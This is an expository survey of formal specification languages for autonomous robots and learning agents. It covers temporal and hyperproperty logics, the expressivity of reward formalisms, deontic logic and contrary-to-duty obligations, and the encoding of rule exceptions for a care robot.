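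CTL also can't express some goals that LTL can. One example is the goal that false alarms eventually stop. In LTL this is F G quiet, which means that from some point on there are no more false alarms. The closest CTL formula, AF AG quiet, is stricter. For example, a robot might have a hidden fault that can cause one false alarm, after which an engineer repairs it. Every trace has at most one false alarm, so F G quiet is true. But on the trace where the fault never shows, a false alarm always remains possible, so the robot never reaches a state where AG quiet is true. No other CTL formula is equivalent to F G quiet either. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both LTL and CTL.

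### Goals that compare traces

Suppose two users, aged 70 and 85, fall down in identical circumstances and both agree to a call. The robot calls after one minute for the younger user and after three minutes for the older one. Both traces comply with R3, and an inspector who saw only one would find nothing wrong.

No trace property can rule this out. A robot that always called after one minute would treat everyone alike, and so would one that always called after three. A trace property that accepts both robots must also accept the robot that makes the older user wait, because each of that robot's traces is also a trace of one of the other two.

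Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for such requirements in 2008. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of traces. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues point out in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) that CTL and CTL* are not enough here, because their formulas can refer to only one path at a time. They proposed HyperLTL, in which a formula begins by naming traces. In these formulas, ∀π means "for every trace π", ∃π means "for some trace π", and calling_π means that the robot is calling on trace π.

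Let "in" stand for everything the robot observes except the user's age, and "act" for everything it does. Equal treatment can then be written as:

∀π ∀π′. (act_π = act_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′)

W is "weak until", and φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, the correction that the earlier "until" formula needed. The formula is true if the robot acts identically towards any two users until it observes some difference between them other than age.

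If the robot observes any difference between two users, even just that one has the curtains open, the formula lets it treat them in completely different ways. The designers can shorten the list of observations to those that might justify different treatment, but then they have to decide what belongs on it. If they include walking speed, the robot may call later for slow walkers, many of whom are old.

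The formula can also be too strict. If the telephone network sometimes delays a call by a minute, two users of the same age in the same circumstances may get different responses, and the formula is false although age plays no part. Clarkson and colleagues give a weaker pattern for systems whose behaviour can vary, known as generalized noninterference. Applied to age, it becomes:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G(age_π″ = age_π ∧ in_π″ = in_π′ ∧ act_π″ = act_π′)

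This means that if one user might receive a treatment, a user of any other age might receive it in the same circumstances. This is a low standard because the formula requires only that the treatment be possible, not that it be equally likely. A robot that usually calls promptly for younger users and hardly ever does so for older ones still satisfies it.

Secrecy has the same structure. If a neighbour who watches the robot should learn nothing about the user's diagnosis, the diagnosis replaces age and "act" covers only what the neighbour can see. Most systems have to reveal something, and HyperLTL can allow for this. For example, Clarkson and colleagues write a policy that lets a program reveal only whether a password is correct. The result depends on what the designers count as visible. A program that counts down from a secret number to zero passes the check if only its output counts as visible,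 but anyone who times it can work out the number.

HyperLTL has limits too. Each formula names a fixed number of traces, so it can relate only that many at once. Suppose the user's daughter wants a fixed time of day at which the robot is free to take her call, whatever has happened earlier. ∀π ∀π′. F(free_π ∧ free_π′) requires only that any two traces have a free moment in common. Imagine three possible days:

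| | Noon | 1 pm | 2 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | free | free | busy |
| Visitor comes | busy | free | free |
| User is ill | free | busy | free |

Any two of these days share a free hour, but no hour is free on all three. Adding a third trace to the formula would fix this case, but not cases with more traces. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) gives the general requirement, that there is a moment at which something is true on every trace, and reports that HyperLTL cannot express it.

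*Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) studies an extension called HyperQPTL, which adds quantified propositions that all traces share. The daughter's request becomes ∃b. ∀π. F b ∧ G(b → free_π), where b marks the time of her call. HyperQPTL can also express what an agent knows, by comparing all the traces that look the same to that agent so far. A program can check any HyperQPTL formula on a finite model, but no program could check every formula if the quantified propositions could differ from trace to trace. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that a checker for the resulting logic could decide whether any counter machine, a simple kind of computer, eventually halts, which no program can do.

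Even with these extensions, Finkbeiner thinks a specification language that would provide a unifying theory for privacy, explainability and fairness is out of reach for now.

### Probabilities, averages and abilities

The designers need a model with a probability on each arrow to express that two users have equal chances of prompt help. The most common logic for such models, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), replaces "on every path" with "with at least this probability". The formula AG(floor → P≥0.95(F≤4 calling)) means that the chance of a call within four minutes is at least 95% after every fall. LTL alone cannot express this, because a single trace either contains the call or does not.

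PCTL compares a probability with a fixed number, so it can require a 95% chance for everyone, but it cannot express that an 85-year-old's chance is the same as a 70-year-old's, whatever that chance is. Finkbeiner lists several logics that combine probabilities with comparisons between traces, including HyperPCTL and PHL.

"In the long run, the robot spends at most a tenth of its time in the bedroom" is a goal about an average. It concerns a single trace, but no finite automaton can check it, because the automaton would have to keep a count that can grow without limit. Researchers instead attach a number to each step and take the limit of the average over longer and longer stretches, which they call the mean payoff. This limit does not depend on any finite period, so a robot that ignores every fall in its first year and none afterwards has the same long-run average of ignored falls as one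 that never ignores a fall.

Engineers can train agents on such goals as well as check them. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) covers goals given by automata and goals about averages. For goals given by automata, the method runs the automaton alongside the environment. The automaton's current state then summarises what the agent needs to know about the past, and engineers can use standard learning algorithms without modification.

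Finally, some goals concern what a particular person can bring about. AG EF stopped means that a path to the robot stopping always exists, but the system may only take that path if the robot cooperates. A user who wants to be able to call the robot off needs a stronger guarantee. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has the operator ⟨⟨user⟩⟩, which means that the user has a strategy that works whatever everyone else does, so the goal becomes AG ⟨⟨user⟩⟩ F stopped. If the robot can ignore the stop button, this formula may be false even though AG EF stopped is true. Standard ATL assumes that everyone can see the complete state of the system, so it cannot express that the user also knows which button to press. Extensions of ATL with knowledge operators can express this.

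### Why there are more properties than formulas

Even the most expressive of these logics leaves out almost all properties. A formula is a finite string of symbols, so one can list all the formulas of a logic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Let *t*ₙ be the trace on which the robot calls at step *n* and at no other step. Define the property D as the set of all traces *t*ₙ on which φₙ is false. D differs from each formula φₙ on the trace *t*ₙ, so no formula in the logic expresses D.

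This is a version of Cantor's diagonal argument. It applies to any language whose expressions are finite strings, including precise English, so it matters little in practice. Designers also have to use finite strings to tell each other what they want, so they will never ask for a property that no language can describe. The practical obstacles are missing operators and unclear terms.

### Specifying goals for learning agents

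Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning also have to choose a language for goals. Through trial and error, the agent uses numerical rewards to learn a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Most algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and are designed to maximise the expected total, giving later rewards less weight.

David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. For example, the robot suggests either a walk or a game of cards every morning and every evening. The designers accept the two policies that suggest different activities in the morning and evening, and reject the two that suggest the same one twice. A Markov reward scores each morning suggestion and each evening suggestion separately. Between them, the two acceptable policies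 make the same four suggestions as the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same combined score. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. They treat an objective as a ranking of all policies from best to worst, with ties allowed. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They settle the question for all 289 ordered pairs. Their main result is that five formalisms can each express a task that none of the other four can:

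| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A goal it suits |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | Probability that the formula is true | Never announce a meal while the user is occupied |
| Limit average rewards | Average reward per step in the long run | Spend little time in the bedroom |
| Reward machines | Expected total reward, where an automaton keeps track of the past | Reward a reminder only if it is the first |
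| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | A function of the expected total Markov reward | Reach a 50% chance of success, with no credit for more |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected total reward, adjusted for how the policy spreads its choices over actions | Vary the topics of conversation |

An LTL formula is either true or false on a trace, so without randomness it can sort policies into only two groups. It cannot rank three robots that call after one, two and three minutes from fastest to slowest.

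LTL can, however, distinguish "never" from "almost never", which reward machines cannot do. If a robot has even a one-in-a-million chance of making a forbidden announcement at each meal, its probability of never making one over an unlimited number of meals is zero. If the chance is exactly zero, that probability jumps to one. A reward machine's score cannot jump this way, because small changes in a policy produce only small changes in the score.

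The comparison covers only finite environments and stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. Subramani and colleagues chose stationary policies because common algorithms learn them, and they report that many but not all of their results carry over to policies with memory. They leave open how hard it is to optimise for each formalism, although they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable.

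A definition based on ranking policies is less suitable for verification than for training. Skalse and Abate, who also use rankings, explain that training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the objective has to order the imperfect ones correctly. If a chosen policy only had to score highest, a Markov reward would exist for any stationary, deterministic policy. A designer who wants to know whether a finished robot satisfies a goal needs only a yes or no, so it doesn't matter for that purpose that LTL cannot rank three acceptable robots.

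Whether reward machines rank below LTL depends on the criterion used to compare them. Subramani and colleagues found that neither ranks above the other. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) later placed reward machines below LTL because they are equivalent to regular expressions and cannot express conditions on infinite traces. Even by its own criterion, the 2026 ordering is slightly too simple, since a reward machine with two states can keep track of every second step and LTL cannot.

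In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list which computations each of 11 goal languages supports and how its expressive power compares with that of Markov rewards. They rate eight as more expressive but do not compare those eight with one another, so the 2023 comparison remains the more detailed guide to expressive power. They also restate a theorem by Bowling and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences over policies exactly when those preferences satisfy the four classic axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about time.

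### What greater expressive power costs

More expressive logics are often, but not always, harder to check. A checker can evaluate a CTL formula in time proportional to the model's size times the formula's length, so designers who need only AG EF can use CTL without making checking harder.

Comparing traces takes more computation. A checker can handle the first equal-treatment formula, which has only ∀ in front, by running two copies of the model side by side. A model with 10,000 states then produces 100 million pairs of states, which is large but often manageable. The weaker version with ∃π″ is harder because the checker must check that a suitable third trace exists for every pair of traces. This can take exponential time in the size of the model, and each further switch between ∀ and ∃ can add another exponential. Clarkson and colleagues called the algorithm in their first prototype impractical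 for real-world programs. Finkbeiner describes faster methods, some of which do not always find an answer.

Designers may also write a contradictory requirement in HyperLTL without being able to detect it, because no program can determine, for every formula in which ∃ follows ∀, whether any set of traces satisfies it.

Logics that quantify over whole sets of traces are harder still to check. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) examines restrictions that might help. Allowing only the smallest or largest sets that satisfy a given formula still leaves too many sets, with no general way to compute them. A tighter restriction allows only sets that are uniquely defined by a step-by-step construction.

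Hyperproperties also complicate monitoring once the robot is in use. One user's log can show that the robot broke R2, but showing unequal treatment requires logs from at least two users. Storing and comparing those logs may conflict with a secrecy goal.

| What settles the goal | Logic | Goal it can express | Goal it cannot express | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | LTL | A call within four minutes of a fall | A check at every second step | Up to exponential in the length of the formula |
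| One trace, with regular patterns | Automata, QPTL | A check at every second step | Help can always still be called | As for LTL with automata; QPTL can cost another exponential per switch between ∃ and ∀ |
| Possible futures | CTL | Help can always still be called | False alarms eventually stop | Model size times formula length |
| Several traces | HyperLTL | Users who differ only in age are treated alike | A fixed hour at which the robot is always free | Polynomial in model size with only ∀; up to exponential or worse when ∀ and ∃ alternate |
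| Probabilities | PCTL | A 95% chance of a call within four minutes | Equal chances for two users | Polynomial in model size, but someone must supply the probabilities |
| Long-run averages | Mean-payoff objectives | At most a tenth of the time in the bedroom | Anything about the first year alone | Polynomial in model size |
| What someone can bring about | ATL | The user can always stop the robot | The user knows how to stop it | Model size times formula length, if everyone sees the full state |

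## Writing obligations, permissions and duties that follow a breach

The logics described so far express what happens or could happen. Some goals concern what ought to happen, including what ought to happen after someone fails to do what they should. Suppose the designers add a rule to R2 that the robot must sound its siren if it has not called emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. They want the robot to make the call, and they want the siren only if it has failed to do so.

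A duty that arises only when another duty has been broken is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. Deontic logic, which has operators for "obligatory", "forbidden" and "permitted", is the traditional tool for such duties. Model checkers mostly work with temporal logics such as LTL, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether LTL can replace deontic logic for this purpose.

### Why "obligatory" does not mean "always true"

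"The robot ought to call" does not mean the same as "the robot always calls", because the robot can have a duty to call and still not do so. If it fails to call, the LTL formula for "the robot always calls" is false, but the duty remains, and the failure is a breach only because that duty was in force.

Permissions are harder to write than obligations. Deontic logic writes O p for "p is obligatory" and O ¬p for "p is forbidden", and usually defines "p is permitted" as ¬O ¬p. The LTL operators G ("always") and F ("eventually") are related in the same way, since F p means ¬G ¬p. A designer who translates "obligatory" as "always" therefore also translates "permitted" as "will eventually happen". This is wrong because a user who is permitted to switch the robot off might never want to.

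Deontic logic has its own difficulties with duties that follow a breach. In standard deontic logic, O p is true if p is true in every ideal world, and at least one ideal world exists, so O p and O ¬p cannot both be true. Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about this logic in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives the usual translation of its four sentences:

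| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | O go |
| It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming | O(go → tell) |
| If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬go → O ¬tell |
| Jones does not go | ¬go |

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In the logic, however, the first two imply O tell, because Jones goes, and so tells his neighbours, in every ideal world. The last two imply O ¬tell, which gives a contradiction.

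Writing both conditionals in the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. O(¬go → ¬tell) follows from O go, because Jones goes in every ideal world. go → O tell follows from ¬go, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the deontic operators, the "if", or the treatment of time.

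One solution is to separate what ideally ought to be the case from what ought to be the case given that a violation has occurred. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) does this using a logic by Carmo and Jones that has an operator for each. For example, a man named Jones ideally ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming, but since he is not going, he ought not to tell them. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) instead handles contrary-to-duty cases by requiring the duties it derives to be consistent with the facts.

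Contrary-to-duty obligations are common in real law. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20, which requires a provider to take corrective action if its high-risk AI system does not conform to the Act. Some of the Act's other examples also involve time, such as a body that no longer meets a requirement, so a logic for them needs temporal operators as well as deontic ones.

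### The privacy act

The best-known argument against using LTL for norms comes from Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, who invented a privacy act with three sections, modelled on Australian law:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
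3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information without looking at it. The destruction excuses the first breach, but it does not mean the organisation ever had permission to collect personal information. The ban on collecting medical information therefore applied, and the organisation broke it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed without hesitation.

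Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. A direct translation of the first two sections would include (G ¬A ∧ A) → G B, meaning that if A is banned but happens anyway, B must follow. This has the same problem with "always" as before, because a broken ban becomes a contradiction. G ¬A ∧ A can never be true, so the duty to destroy the information could never arise.

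Governatori therefore defined a new operator, ⊗, from LTL's own operators. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ is always true, or if φ fails at some point and ψ is true then or later. With this operator, he translated the act as follows:

| | Formula | What it is meant to express |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, and destroying it compensates for a breach |
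| N2 | C → F A | With a court order, collecting personal information is permitted |
| N3 | G ¬A → G ¬D | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information |
| N4 | F A → F D | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information |

The organisation's behaviour corresponds to a trace on which C is never true, A and D are true at step 1, and B is true at step 2. All four formulas are true on this trace. N1 is true because B follows A, and N2 because there is no court order. N3 is true because A happens, which makes G ¬A false. N4 is true because A and D both happen. A checker would therefore accept behaviour that the lawyers consider illegal.

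Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. N2 and N4 treat "permitted" as "will eventually happen", and N3 replaces "forbidden" with "never happens", so the ban on collecting medical information no longer applies if personal information is illegally collected even once. Under the same translation, an organisation that obtains a court order and then decides not to collect anything also violates N2, although it has done nothing wrong.

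Their alternative does not translate the sections one by one. They classify the traces directly, using ordinary LTL:

| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))) |

On a fully compliant trace, nobody collects anything without a court order. On a weakly compliant trace, somebody collects personal information illegally, but that information is always destroyed afterwards, and nobody collects medical information without an order. Every other trace is violating. The organisation's trace is violating, as the lawyers also concluded, because it includes collecting medical information (D) without a court order (C).

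This settles the example, but not the whole dispute. Governatori had already conceded that his argument rules out only one translation, and that people could instead describe the compliant traces directly. He considered this useless because they would have to do the legal reasoning before writing the formulas, and because the check would always succeed if they derived the formulas from the system they were checking.

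The objection about derived formulas doesn't apply here, because Alechina and colleagues derived theirs from the act, so a hospital's software could either satisfy or violate them. The objection about legal reasoning is stronger, because a person had to work out that the permission to collect personal information mentioned in section 3 means having a court order. If parliament also permitted collection with the subject's consent, section 3 would cover the new case without rewording, but somebody would have to replace C in all three formulas.

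A few years earlier, Gorín, Mera and Schapachnik (2011) designed a tool for finding inconsistencies in legal texts. In *A Software Tool for Legal Drafting*, they read "obligatory" as "always" and translate rules into LTL, but they exclude rules of this kind, whose condition is that another duty or permission is in force. The tool checks each permission against the behaviour the other rules allow, rather than translating "permitted" as "will eventually happen", and reports an incoherence if the text permits something it also forbids.

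Even a correct translation can let one act of compensation cover many breaches. In the formula for weak compliance, one act of destruction can excuse a hundred earlier illegal collections, unless B means that the organisation has destroyed everything it collected. Gorín and colleagues describe the same problem with fines for driving through red lights, where "if you cross on red, you eventually pay" lets one payment cancel many offences. They solve this by adding a counter to the model that goes up with each fine and down with each payment, and requiring payment whenever it is above zero.

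### Duties as operators and duties as sets of traces

The two sides were partly answering different questions, which Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) separate in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that LTL cannot have an operator that behaves like "obligatory", but that an LTL formula can, with some qualifications, pick out the traces on which nobody breaks a duty.

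Their Theorem 1 concerns a possible operator O(p, q) for "p is obligatory when q". They require the formula O(p, q) to be true on exactly the traces that comply with the duty. The theorem states that no such operator exists, provided that at least one duty can be complied with. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take a trace that complies with the duty. O(p, q) is true on it.
2. The negation, ¬O(p, q), should mean that p is not obligatory when q, which is a permission.
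3. Nobody can violate a permission, so the trace complies with this one too.
4. ¬O(p, q) is therefore also true on the trace, which is a contradiction.

Step 4 assumes that a permission, like a duty, is true on exactly the traces that comply with it. The requirement was stated only for duties, and the ordinary formula G(q → p) meets it for them, since it is true on exactly the traces where p holds whenever q does. Its negation, F(q ∧ ¬p), means that somebody broke the duty, not that there was no duty. The proof shows that if truth and compliance must coincide for permissions as well, an operator cannot both be true on exactly the compliant traces and express a permission when negated. The proof does not depend on time, so it also applies to other logics with ordinary negation. Deontic logics avoid the problem because O p can be true when p is false.

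A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. Exactly the same things could happen in two homes even if only one of the robots had a duty to call. An LTL formula about smoke and calls would have the same truth value in both homes, so it cannot express that the robot ought to call. The designers could add an atomic proposition, mustCall, to mark when the duty is in force, but LTL does not help them decide when that is.

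Neufeld and colleagues define a compliance specification as an LTL formula that is true on exactly the traces where no rule is broken. For a single duty, the formula is G(q → p). For a larger rule set, designers can write each exception into the condition of the rule it limits, or use a program that Neufeld and colleagues provide.

The program goes through every combination of true and false atomic propositions. For each one, a theorem prover for a deontic logic derives which duties apply. If the combination violates any of them, the program adds it to a list of bad states, and the final formula requires the system never to enter a bad state. Twenty propositions give about a million combinations, but the program has to run only once, before training. This partly answers Governatori's objection, because a program does the legal reasoning and can repeat it after an amendment.

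Duties about actions are harder to handle this way, because the propositions describe states. A program can represent "cut down a tree" as a step from a cell with a tree to a cell with wood. But walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already has wood matches the same description, so a ban on cutting down trees may also ban the walk.

### Full and weak compliance

Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more serious problem for compliance specifications. Neufeld and colleagues define two standards for a trace:

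- A trace is fully compliant if it complies with every duty.
- A trace is weakly compliant if, for every duty it breaks, it complies with a contrary-to-duty obligation that the breach triggers.

Let "late" mean that two minutes have passed since the smoke alarm without a call. The original duty is then G ¬late, and the siren rule is G(late → siren). Full compliance requires both, but G ¬late ∧ G(late → siren) is equivalent to G ¬late alone, because a robot that is never late never has a duty to sound the siren. More generally, under full compliance, removing a contrary-to-duty obligation does not change which traces satisfy the specification (Proposition 1).

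Under weak compliance, the original duty disappears instead, and the specification is just G(late → siren). A robot that is never late satisfies it, and so does a robot that is late every time but always sounds its siren. Proposition 2 establishes this reduction for rule sets where no other rule depends on the original duty being in force and breaching the contrary-to-duty obligation triggers no further duty. Both propositions also assume that no other duties conflict with these two.

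James Forrester's "gentle murder" example, published in 1984, shows why neither standard may be acceptable. It has two duties: do not kill, and if you kill, kill gently. Full compliance requires only that nobody kills, so a gentle killer and a brutal one fail equally. Weak compliance requires only that any killing be gentle, so a gentle killer passes, as does someone who never kills. Most people would rank the person who never kills first and the brutal killer last, but a single formula can only divide the three into those who pass and those who fail.

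Weak compliance is more reasonable for the privacy act, which accepts destroying the data as a remedy. Even there, Governatori calls a compensated breach less ideal than no breach. The three formulas of Alechina and colleagues preserve this distinction as long as their user also records that full compliance is better than weak compliance.

Designers who choose full compliance can still check the contrary-to-duty obligation separately. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, to place an order. The method finds the states that follow a breach of the first duty and checks the second duty from there. For the robot, engineers would start the checker in states where the call is already late and see whether the siren follows. This tests how the robot behaves after a failure,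 but it does not compare a failure with a success.

### The merchant in the forest

Neufeld and colleagues built a small game to see how the two standards affect an agent's behaviour. A merchant crosses a forest, collecting wood and ore to sell at a market on the other side. Bandits attack if the merchant enters a dangerous area. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods or try to escape, which always fails in this version. Without any rules, the most profitable route goes through both dangerous areas, and the merchant fights the bandits.

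The designers then give the merchant two "pacifist" rules: it must stay out of dangerous areas, and if it is in one, it must hand over its goods. The merchant can't keep the first rule on any trip to the market, because it has to pass through one dangerous area to leave home. The designers want it to hand over its goods in that area and then avoid the second dangerous area.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
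| Full compliance, G ¬danger | The merchant cannot leave the area around its home |
| Weak compliance, G(danger → (hasGoods ∧ X ¬hasGoods)) | The best route goes through both dangerous areas |
| A deontic reasoner that checks each action | The merchant behaves as the designers want |

The reasoner, called a normative supervisor, removes any action that would immediately break a rule. If every available action would break one, it allows only the least bad. This works here, but it requires running a theorem prover while the agent acts, and the supervisor does not look ahead to avoid situations in which every action breaks a rule.

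The two LTL results rest on logic rather than experiments. Neufeld and colleagues chose the best permitted routes by hand because the tool for enforcing the formulas during learning was still under development. This is only a minor weakness, since the formulas determine which routes are allowed.

The designers want the merchant to enter dangerous areas no more often than necessary. Whether a trip meets this goal depends on which other trips were possible, so the goal is not a trace property, and no LTL formula expresses it for every map. An LTL formula that allows the first dangerous area and forbids the second is easy to write, but it would be right only for this map.

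### Ranking breaches

More recent work keeps LTL but gives up the single formula. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) write a separate formula for the violation of each rule and attach a penalty to it. The merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area, and another 120 if the bandits attack and it does not hand over its goods. After 5,000 rounds of training, it hands over its goods in the first area and avoids the second. (The game forced it to keep moving towards the market, so it could not stay at home.)

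The penalties must apply every time a rule is broken. A formula such as F danger stays true once the merchant has entered one dangerous area, so without a reset, entering a second would bring no further penalty. The program therefore resets after each violation.

Rewarding compliance is not equivalent to punishing violations. A formula like G(tree → ¬cut) is true as long as the merchant stays away from trees, so the merchant would earn a reward at every step for doing nothing. In one small example, no reward works, because it would have to exceed 103 points to stop the merchant from cutting down a tree but stay below 60 to stop it from lingering among the bandits to collect more rewards.

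Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed how to compute them a year later in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025). The designers rank the rules, and the method finds the smallest penalties for which the best policy first minimises violations of the top rule, then violations of the next, and so on. For the pacifist merchant, the penalty is 2.9 points for breaching the more important duty, to stay out of danger, and 67.7 points for breaching the other rule. The more important duty has the smaller penalty because a penalty only has to outweigh what the merchant would gain from the breach.

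The compliance formulas could not provide this guarantee, but it has limits. It covers the best policy, which training may not find, and it gives less weight to later violations, so an agent can improve its score by postponing a breach. The computation is also slow, taking about two and a half hours for another pair of rules in the same small game.

A strict ranking can also produce absurd behaviour. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) imagine a self-driving car whose highest-ranked rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car never leaves the garage. They use a softer ranking, in which a large improvement on a lower rule can justify a slight increase in violations of a higher one. The logic does not determine what counts as large or slight, so somebody has to make that value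 judgement.

One test of the approach used the video game Pac-Man. In one version, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but must eat one before its score reaches 100, and must stop for a turn after eating any ghost. The two rules about eating conflict, so a breach is unavoidable. The trained agents ate an average of 0.86 ghosts per game and violated the duty to stop an average of 0.0 times. They had learned the contrary-to-duty obligation to stop after eating a ghost, even though they regularly broke the duty not to eat ghosts.

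### When a compliance formula is enough

A compliance formula is enough if the designers would be equally satisfied with every trace that makes it true and do not need to compare the traces that make it false. This suggests a rule of thumb:

- If the system can always keep the original duty, use full compliance. Any breach is then a fault for the engineers to fix, and they can check separately what the system does after one.
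- If a breach followed by the remedy is as acceptable as no breach, use weak compliance. A library that charges for late returns may not mind which of the two it gets.
- If a breach may be unavoidable and the remedy is only second best, write a violation formula for each rule and rank the breaches.

The siren rule needs a ranking. G ¬late may be false however well the engineers design the robot, because the telephone network can fail. A robot that never tries to call could still satisfy G(late → siren) by sounding the siren.

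## Exceptions and unforeseen circumstances

A duty can also be overridden without anybody violating it. A robot that opens the curtains when the user asks respects the user's autonomy, but if the user is undressed, people on the street may see them. The designers then need to write an exception that specifies whether autonomy or privacy takes priority.

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, work through this case for a robot that helps people dress. They begin with a simple rule to open the curtains whenever the user asks. Users, carers, lawyers and other stakeholders then look for situations in which the rule would damage something else they care about. The first exception is that if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. This protects privacy, but a refusal may upset the user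 badly, so a second exception tells the robot to open the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. The result is:

*Open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, in which case keep them closed and explain, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case open them.*

Suppose for now that "dressed" and "highly distressed" are simply true or false.

### Nested exceptions and folded conditions

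Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, read this as a nested rule, in which each exception applies to the response just before it. They translate it into three conditionals without any "unless":

- If the user asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain.
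- If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

Two of these have the same response, so the designers can fold them into one condition. In LTL, the whole rule becomes:

G((asks ∧ (dressed ∨ distressed)) → opens) ∧ G((asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed) → (¬opens ∧ explains))

Feng and colleagues automate this kind of folding. Their tool turns "unless underDressed" at the end of a rule into "and not underDressed" in its trigger. If the exception has its own response, the tool creates a second rule that applies only when the exception does.

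The folded form suits a model checker, but people seem to prefer the nested one. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) developed the rule language in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. These experts strongly preferred "unless" to alternatives such as if-then-else because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. The nested form also preserves some of the reasoning, whereas the folded condition "dressed or distressed" does not show that the designers gave up some privacy to avoid distress.

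### What "unless" leaves open

On its own, "unless" does not specify what happens when the exception holds; that requires an "in which case" clause. Troquard and colleagues give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". This seems to imply that she does not attend if she is in Rome, but one can add without contradiction that she may then attend remotely. They therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and read "p unless q" as "if not q, then p", which is equivalent to "p or q".

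A chain of exceptions causes more trouble. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, point out that under Quine's reading "p unless q unless r" could mean p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which are not equivalent. Let p mean that the robot opens the curtains, q that the user is undressed and r that the user is highly distressed. After a request, the two formulas require the following:

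| User | Intended rule | p ∨ q ∨ r | (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | Open | Open |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open | No requirement | Open |
| Undressed, calm | Keep closed and explain | No requirement | Open |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | No requirement | No requirement |

Neither formula expresses the rule, and the second requires the robot to expose a calm, undressed user. Assadi and Inverardi replace "unless" with explicit branches: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else, if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else, open them. This removes the ambiguity because the robot checks the branches in order and exactly one applies. (The explanation to the user has dropped out and would have to go back into the second branch.)

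Their general template turns "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁ in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". If c₀ means that the user asks, as it does in the original rule, the robot will open the curtains at every request and never reach the exceptions. The repaired curtain rule works because c₀ now means that the user is dressed.

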